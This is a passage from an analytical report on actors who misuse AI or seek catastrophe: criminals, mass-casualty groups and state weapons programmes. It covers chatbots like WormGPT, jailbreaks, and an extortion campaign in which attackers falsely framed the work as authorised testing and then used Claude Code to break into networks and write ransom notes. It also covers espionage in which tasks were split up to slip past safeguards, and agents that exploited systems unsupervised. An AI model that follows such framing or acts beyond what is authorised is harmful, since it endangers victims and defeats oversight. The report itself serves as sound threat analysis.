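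Someone who welcomed succession might skip precautions against loss of control, such as checking whether a model resists being shut down. Sutton's public statements don't show that he would skip them. Probably no more than a handful of developers who welcome succession build their own AI systems, and none is known to control the training of a frontier model.

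## Criminals who want money: from WormGPT to AI-assisted extortion

People who remove refusals on principle usually give the resulting models away. In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began charging for similar chatbots, with names like WormGPT and FraudGPT, that would supposedly write scam emails and malicious software without refusing. By 2026, most criminals who used AI were using the same commercial models as everyone else, and the more skilled criminals used AI agents for parts of their break-ins. Very few of these criminals develop AI in the ordinary sense.

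### What the criminal chatbots were

The sellers often claimed to have retrained a model on hacking material, but most had done much less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined nearly 100,000 discussions of AI on criminal forums from November 2022 to December 2025. In one, the apparent makers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that 212 such services ran on only eight underlying ones. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* reports that the maker of a later product, promoted on the dark web, said it was based on ChatGPT Turbo.

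The early products also worked badly. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* describes a test in which researchers had criminal services write attack code. Against one real program, 22 of the attacks could run, but none altered or exposed any data. Against a practice website with deliberate flaws, seven of 39 succeeded, but not by exploiting the flaws the researchers had specified.

Forum users mostly asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots helped beginners produce working tools. Interest faded from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models. By the end of that year, they complained that jailbreaks rarely lasted longer than a week. The researchers had expected to criticize AI companies' safeguards, but they concluded that bypassing even leaky ones takes criminals enough time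 and effort to make large-scale misuse harder.

### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who got much more out of a mainstream model by using Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model write programs and run them on a computer. The criminal's campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

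The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped the operator break into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs so that antivirus software would miss them. It then copied and sorted the victims' records, which included medical files, bank details and a defence contractor's documents. It used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note.

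Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a victim's files and charge for the key. This operator threatened to publish the stolen data instead, and usually asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The operator chose the general methods, but Claude made many other decisions, such as which data to take.

Anthropic concluded that one person with an AI agent can now have the impact of a criminal team. The number of victims makes this plausible, but how much Claude helped is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many organisations the same person could have robbed without it. Anthropic didn't report whether any victims paid.

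Anthropic also did not explain how it first detected the operator. It generally finds such accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It banned the operator's accounts, began building a filter for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. If the operator had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, only the victims could have noticed anything.

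### What the threat reports of 2026 add

AI agents did more of the work in later cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys left in the code. Another operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third, the attacker broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to thousands of its customers.

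Criminals have also begun to use AI to find new software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a plan by several criminal groups to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular administration tool. The tool's makers didn't know about the flaw, which let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the criminals, partly because their program contained tutorial-style notes and an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's makers and may have stopped the attack before it started.

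Fraud needs less skill. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that used both an automated chatbot and hand-typed prompts to target young men in Indonesia.

The best figures on scale come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how dangerous its use of AI was. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain some of the rise. Most account holders used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 used it to work on malware, but only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered.

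Other evidence supports this but is weaker. In November 2026, the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency described continuing agent activity of "low sophistication but high volume" in the newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), without saying who was behind it. The headline figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from a poll of 1,200 security and IT professionals by Semperis, a cybersecurity company. Victims can rarely see which tools an attacker used, so the 84% mostly measures what respondents believe.

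Hughes and colleagues are much less alarmed, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". They extended their study to July 2026 and found that forum users had taken up Claude in large numbers that year, mainly for ordinary programming. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get useful results. Others said they had finished a piece of software with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it.

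The two sides disagree partly because they observe different criminals. AI companies publish their most striking cases, while open forums attract beginners and leave out the groups that talk in private. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling the new tools on the forums by now. This is a good argument about specialised criminal products, but it is less convincing about agents, because a criminal who can use Claude Code doesn't need to buy an imitation of it on a forum. Forum evidence is probably a good guide to the typical criminal but a poor one to the most capable.

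### Why criminals rarely train or modify models

According to Hughes and colleagues, essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the money, equipment or knowledge to develop a frontier model. Criminals also have little reason to try, because a gang that spent even a small part of what GPT-4 cost to train would get a worse model than it could rent for a few dollars. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* also concludes that misusing existing models is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building new ones.

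Stealing access can be cheaper still. A company that builds Claude into its products pays for it through an API key, a long password that identifies the customer to Anthropic. Anthropic explains that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity appears to come from the owner. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another group attacked around thirty AI companies in four days, looking for keys and for a way into an unreleased Claude model, but it never reached the model. Criminals also cheat each other. One group sold discounted access to what it claimed was Claude but was really a different model, and stole its customers' login details.

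Open-weight models attract criminals because nobody can ban the user and a jailbreak that works once will keep working, so forum users share jailbreaks for them. But these users also find the models slower and less useful than commercial ones, and the models need expensive hardware. The further open-weight models trail in hacking ability, the more a criminal loses by switching to them. If companies made commercial models much harder to misuse, more criminals would probably switch despite the loss.

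Some criminals modify models, mostly where a small one is good enough. In 2023 a forum user offered to digitally undress any woman in a photograph for $1, using an AI the seller claimed to have built with three partners. People who make sexual images of children also retrain image models, though often not for money. Most other criminals can download a model someone else has already modified. About 400 of the applications that 10a Labs found running on uncensored models were explicitly malicious, and their makers didn't need to remove the models' refusals themselves.

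### Whether to count them as developers

Most profit-seeking criminals are only users, including those who rent a jailbroken chatbot. Someone who removes a model's refusals and sells the result is a developer. Between the two are people who don't modify the model but build an agent around it, with hacking tools, a memory and instructions for working through a list of targets. Guru and colleagues found that this surrounding software distinguished the most dangerous operation they had seen, a state-linked espionage campaign that used no more hacking techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts.

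It makes sense to count the agent builders as developers of an AI system, though not of a model. They are also among the most careless. The group that attacked the thirty AI companies ran agents that looked for flaws in live websites and exploited them without human supervision. An agent like that could damage systems its operator never meant to touch, which would be a small loss of control. If it used an open-weight model on hijacked machines, perhaps nobody could stop it.

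Ordinary criminals won't test their AI tools for safety, so the precautions that matter are those taken by the companies whose models they rent. These companies can refuse criminals' requests or ban them. Weak safeguards, like those of Grok 4.5, therefore help criminals who could never have built such a model themselves.

### Whether crime for money could become catastrophic

An extortionist needs victims who are alive, able to pay and confident that paying will help. Mass death would end that income and bring a far more determined police response. Unlike someone who wants to kill many people, a profit-seeking criminal has good reason to avoid a catastrophe and has no use for a pandemic virus, except perhaps as a bluff.

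The greater danger is an attack that spreads further than the attackers intended, and the best precedent is NotPetya. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a network, it copied itself from machine to machine using stolen passwords and an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It soon reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

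NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it was a state operation disguised as a crime, and the program could not restore the files of victims who paid. It shows how far malicious software can spread, but it is poor evidence that criminals would release something similar. The attackers didn't need to collect payments or negotiate with victims, so they had less reason than criminals to limit the damage.

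Criminals could still cause something like it by accident. The attack that Google may have stopped was meant to hit many organisations at once, and the theft from one software supplier reached thousands of its customers. Such access can also extend to physical equipment. After breaking into an energy company, the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current in home electric car chargers. They wanted a ransom, but they might sell such access to a buyer who wanted to do damage.

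Even a repeat of NotPetya, which did about $10 billion in damage, would fall well short of the thresholds in the expert survey of AI risks, which were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Ordinary extortion could reach $100 billion only through the combined losses from many attacks. SecurityInfoWatch's *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (2026) reports 749 ransomware incidents worldwide in May 2026, or about 9,000 a year at that rate. Each would have to cost more than $11 million on average to total $100 billion in a year. A financial catastrophe is therefore conceivable, but a million deaths from crime for money would require a very unusual accident, or a customer with aims other than money.

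### How many such groups exist

There seems to be no direct count of criminal groups that use AI. The 832 banned accounts are the best starting point, although some belonged to state hackers and one gang can hold several accounts. They also come from a single company, and Guru and colleagues included only bans they had enough detail on. Allowing for other companies' customers, a reasonable guess is that several hundred to a few thousand groups and individuals use AI for serious hacking or extortion. Far more use it for petty fraud. Judging by the 400 or so malicious applications, probably hundreds at most build their own agents or modify models, and perhaps only a few dozen alter a model's weights.

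Reported cases probably undercount all of these. A company sees only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the threat actors OpenAI follows may switch between models during one operation. Activity on a stolen key looks at first like a legitimate customer's. Victims who pay may never tell anyone, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't appear in any AI company's figures.

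## Groups and individuals who want mass death: Aum Shinrikyo and later cases

A few groups have wanted to kill as many people as possible, unlike extortionists, who need their victims alive. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, scientists and several years to work, yet its biological weapons apparently never hurt anyone. Why they failed is a good guide to how much AI could help a similar group.

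### What Aum wanted and what it had

Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his team interviewed the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had focused on the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties, and had apparently never questioned members closely about the biological ones.

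Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it with attacks (Bleek, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then members had murdered a follower who tried to leave, a lawyer for members' families, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

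By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult also pursued ideas closer to science fiction, such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. It never stopped seeking a weapon of mass destruction, but it had little patience for the technical problems of any one project.

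### Why the biological weapons failed

In 1990 cult members sprayed a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 tonnes of the liquid. It had not harmed the mice they tested it on, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax, some of it from the roof of a cult building in a residential area. Police took samples after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The tests showed that the cult had sprayed a strain used in vaccines.

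A lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Two key members told the researchers that the anthrax team knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal through genetic engineering. Bleek thinks this was almost certainly beyond the team's ability. Endo, the cult's expert, specialized in viruses, but both projects used bacteria.

The cult's lack of practical skill was a bigger problem. Its cultures became contaminated, and one member recalled that a pump meant to spread anthrax "spouted like a whale". "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers call this tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down.

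Much of the cult's trouble came from how it organised itself. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and they avoided legitimate suppliers for fear of being traced. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, which may help explain why the cult produced tonnes of material before anyone had shown that it worked. The police were "remarkably lax", in the study's words, but even occasional police action disrupted the programme. When officers arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

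Any one of several failures would probably have stopped the attacks on its own. Asahara concluded instead that Americans had exaggerated bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek accepts that biological weapons are harder to make than people often suggest, but he warns that a less inept group might avoid some of Aum's mistakes. Aum is also a single, very unusual case, so it provides limited evidence about other groups.

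### The nerve gas attacks

Aum did better with chemistry. Danzig's explanation was that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, and the cult could buy the necessary equipment and materials openly. In 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto to kill the judges in a commercial dispute. Fox News' *Study* reports that the wind shifted, so the judges survived but eight people in a nearby apartment building died. The subway attack the following year killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. (CNAS puts the total for both attacks at 20 deaths, not 21.)

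Danzig's team estimated, as a rule of thumb, that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The easier weapons also do less damage. Sarin stops spreading once it disperses, whereas a contagious virus can infect people far from the attack. The subway attack would have had to be more than 75,000 times as deadly to reach the expert survey's threshold of a million deaths. A modern Aum would therefore come close to that threshold mainly by succeeding with biological weapons, where the original group failed.

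### Willing, able and organised

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that researchers had paid little attention to who would cause a catastrophe if they had the means. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists Torres's five types of agent: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Any of them might act through error or terror. A superintelligent AI that turned on people would count as loss of control, and rogue states belong under state programmes. The other three count as mass-casualty actors when they intend the deaths.

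A later typology, in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts such people by goal instead of identity. The goals are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off an apocalyptic war or cause human extinction. Aum wanted an apocalypse that its own members would survive. A group like that has some reason to avoid a pandemic virus, which could kill its members too, but someone who wants extinction does not. Such a person might also deliberately release an AI agent with destructive goals. That would begin as misuse, but if nobody could stop the agent, the result would be hard to distinguish from loss of control.

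Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many people want mass death. Torres compiled a list of people who had said they wanted to kill everyone, and Knutsson objected that it leaves out anyone who kept quiet about it. On the other hand, many people who say such things would never act on them.

A willing person also has to be able to make the weapon, and a project that takes months or years needs enough organisation to continue in secret after repeated failures. Aum was willing throughout and organised enough to keep trying for about five years, but it managed to make only chemical weapons. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would have had the skill and the material. Some of the letters told readers to take penicillin, so the sender was probably not trying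 to kill as many people as possible.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured several other people. Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* attributes the attack partly to efilism, the belief that life brings so much suffering that it would be better for all of it, including humanity, to end.

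In June federal agents arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington State, and accused him of supplying chemicals for the explosives. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that the two men had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. The authorities said the suspects used an AI chat program to help plan the attack, according to a CNBC story in the AI Incident Database. Park died in custody three weeks after his arrest, so no court tested the allegations against him.

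The case shows that people with this motive exist and will use a chatbot if they have one, but it is very weak evidence about mass death. The bomb gutted the clinic but killed only the bomber and damaged no embryos. Terrorists were building large bombs long before chatbots existed. Anders Behring Breivik made one alone in Norway in 2011, using information he found online. He also recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any.

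### Two experiments on how much AI helps novices

If lack of skill is what stops people like Bartkus, it matters how much skill AI can supply. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory experiment on this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters against dangerous biology requests were switched off.

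Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main test was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect.

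AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

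The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect, though it does count against a very large one.

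A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had much more worrying results. The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that can be done at a computer. Ten participants had no scientific background and switched between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and programming skills, and mostly did one long task each.

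Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Four of the problem sets allowed a comparison with experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held down their scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so many participants probably got less out of them than they could have.

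### Why both results can be true

The two studies used similar models but measured different things. Someone answering a written question needs the right information, which they can often copy from the model, but someone in a laboratory also has to recognise whether cells look healthy, keep a sample clean and notice when the model's advice is wrong. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and novices could not easily tell.

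The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a novice can make something, and the computer study about planning, but neither covers a whole attack. Hong and colleagues' participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials and never had to hide what they were doing, so their 5% success rate overstates what an amateur could do alone. But they had only eight weeks, whereas Aum kept trying for years.

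The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in either study, but it is unclear how much this would change the results. Better models should make fewer mistakes with DNA, and people have had more practice at using them. A model that watches through a camera might also teach some of the skills that participants learned from YouTube. The gap between the two studies could shrink quickly if practical skill can be broken down into many small pieces of explicit advice, but better advice would help less if skill depends mainly on repetition. Only another laboratory trial could settle this, and the models it tests will probably be out of date by the time the results are published.

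Safeguards on commercial models offer limited protection against the misuse of models like those in these experiments. Judging by the US government's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro is roughly as capable overall as the models in both studies, and a group could run it privately and remove its refusals.

### What AI would have changed for Aum

A chatbot could have filled many of the gaps in Endo's knowledge. Aum's secrecy limited whom it could ask for help, but a model running on the cult's own computers could have provided expert advice without involving anyone who might inform the police. This privacy is probably the largest advantage that AI would have given the cult, and neither experiment measured it.

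Judging by Hong and colleagues' results, AI would have helped less with practical skill. But Aum's senior members were not novices, and people with scientific training can ask better questions and spot more of a model's errors, so Endo might have gained more than an undergraduate would. Even a modest improvement at each attempt could add up for a group willing to keep trying through years of failure. Biological AI models, few of which have any safeguards, are also more useful to someone with Endo's background than to a beginner.

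The cult's organisation would have been the hardest thing for an AI model to fix. Members sprayed their toxin even though the mice were unharmed, which was evidence that it didn't work. A model's output might have made the failure plain, but Asahara's lieutenants would still have wanted to bring him good news. Access to a model also wouldn't have made the cult less afraid of a police raid.

Aum faced several obstacles, so removing one or two would probably not have been enough. Suppose a group must overcome four independent obstacles and has a 30% chance of overcoming each. Its overall chance of success is about 0.8%. If AI doubles its chance of overcoming two of them, the overall chance rises to about 3.2%. That is still small, but it is four times as high, and the increase would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill millions.

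### How rare the combination has been

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, found that Aum was the only group until then to have tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. About a decade later, Bleek counted two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the 2001 letters. A broader count would add al-Qaeda, which worked on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001, and the guru Rajneesh's followers, who gave about 750 people in Oregon food poisoning in 1984, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. That makes four cases in about forty years, and only Aum and al-Qaeda clearly wanted mass death.

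None of the four is known to have killed more than five people with a biological weapon, far fewer than many experts feared after the subway attack. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, suggests that attention to Aum may have led security agencies to neglect more conventional terrorism.

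These counts probably miss some failed attempts. The authorities didn't notice Aum's sprayings in 1990, and they might never have learned of them if the cult had stopped there. There seems to be no known case of a mass-casualty actor training or modifying an AI model. A group as rich as Aum could afford to fine-tune one, but it would have little need to, because others release uncensored models for free.

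The record is also too short to show that the danger is negligible. In the 36 years since Aum's first attempt, no group or individual outside government has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. But if the chance of such an attack had been 8% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. A much higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the record is consistent with a rate of a few percent a year. In nearly all of those years, nobody had an AI model that could help with an attack.

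## State programmes with goals of their own: Soviet biological weapons and military AI

In 1990, while Aum Shinrikyo was spraying a harmless liquid around Tokyo, the Soviet Union had 13 tested biological agents and the weapons to deliver them. Tens of thousands of people worked on its programme, which violated a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped write.

A state programme can be dangerous for reasons that rarely apply to a careless company. Its scientists may understand safety as well as anyone, but their superiors may decide that an enemy is a greater danger than an accident. Secrecy lets the programme hide its accidents. Governments can also exempt their own work from the rules they set for others, as the European Union did when it excluded purely military and national security systems from its AI Act.

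### Why the Soviet Union signed a ban and expanded its programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed.

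*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His proposal reached generals who thought the United States was ahead militarily and whose troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in 1969.

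Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that Nixon had disarmed. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons facility in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American agencies had given Moscow some reason for doubt by using a double agent to pass on false claims that the American programme continued in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the decision. Either way, the motives were ordinary ones for a government and its scientists, and the officials weren't hoping for an apocalypse as Aum's leaders were.

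The Soviet programme had the facilities, staff and production capacity that Aum lacked. It ran 40 to 50 facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and under Biopreparat, an agency posing as a civilian biotechnology business. According to *Nuclear blindness*, the defence ministry's sites probably employed 15,000 people in addition to Biopreparat's staff. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. The bombers and bomblets that would have carried the agents could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg thinks the targets must have been in Europe and China.

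### The Sverdlovsk accident

Soviet officials had known for decades how dangerous an escaped pathogen could be. In 1937 a scientist at a military institute infected himself with plague without realising it, then travelled to Moscow to report on his vaccine research. He and two people he infected died. Zilinskas writes that the Kremlin decided the institute had endangered the capital and moved it to an island in a lake. After the Second World War, the army nevertheless set up an anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, which had 1.2 million inhabitants by the time of the accident.

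In the spring of 1979, someone at the plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without one, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. People nearby began dying within days. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, and several scientists in the audience found it plausible.

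Some of those scientists later went to Sverdlovsk to check. They interviewed families, copied names from gravestones and obtained a list the government had used to pay compensation. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. About nine in ten of the patients they could map had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from the military compound. Five who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes beside the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip that day and rarely did so again that month. Sheep died of anthrax as far as 50 kilometres away in the same direction.

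The cover-up also affected the emergency response. Medical teams gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but officials also burned meat at roadblocks and put up posters about sick animals. Meselson and colleagues found that the military had taken little or no part in the public health measures, although it was best placed to know what had happened. The outbreak ended anyway because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. The programme had produced plague and smallpox too, and if either had escaped, a cover-up of a few days could have let an epidemic spread well beyond the city.

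The accident resembled a loss of control, because harm spread in a way nobody intended and the people responsible had reason to hide it. A secret military AI laboratory would have a similar reason to keep quiet if one of its systems escaped. Its staff might also believe they could recapture the system before anyone noticed.

### What the ban achieved without inspections

The Sverdlovsk outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but they learned the size of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents Kremlin documents on what officials did next. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all the earlier denials, and the foreign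 ministry backed down. In May, a senior official sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. That August, the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and his government agreed to let outsiders into the defence ministry's sites. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Efforts on the civilian side went better. American and European money helped convert Biopreparat's facilities to legitimate work,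 and hardly any of the weapons technology seems to have reached other countries.

The convention therefore failed to stop the largest programme it covered. It forced the Soviet Union to hide the work, and it gave other governments grounds to demand an end to it once Pasechnik had disclosed it, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Inspections might have exposed the programme sooner, although they don't guarantee proof. Western experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 left with stronger suspicions but no confession.

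### Chinese military research and espionage

The Soviet government had to build its own weapons laboratories, but an army that wants AI can start with a model that a company has given away. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a chatbot built by researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta replied that its terms prohibited this use and that one outdated model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI, but it could not take the weights back. ChatBIT was a modest research project, trained on about 100,000 military dialogues, and nobody has shown that Chinese forces used it in operations. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies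 and their contractors use Llama.

The Chinese army needs American models less now that Chinese ones have improved so much. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen army procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that supposedly used a DeepSeek model to drive itself. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment existed outside brochures and patents. The rules DeepSeek adopted in December 2026 may delay the release of a dangerous model, but any army can download one that the company publishes. In a 2021 position paper, China's government called for prudence in military AI and said that no country should use it to seek absolute military advantage.

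The best-documented case of suspected Chinese state hackers using AI involved an American model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords that didn't work.

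Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for them to check the attribution. China's government says it opposes hacking, and it routinely dismisses such accusations as unproven. The attribution is plausible given the targets, but it depends on Anthropic's own account.

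American intelligence agencies also break into foreign networks. An American company that caught them using its model would have much less reason to publish a report, and might not be allowed to. America's rivals therefore probably account for a smaller share of this activity than of the public cases.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

More is known about American military AI, because journalists and the companies involved talk about it. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

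The cause is still disputed. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

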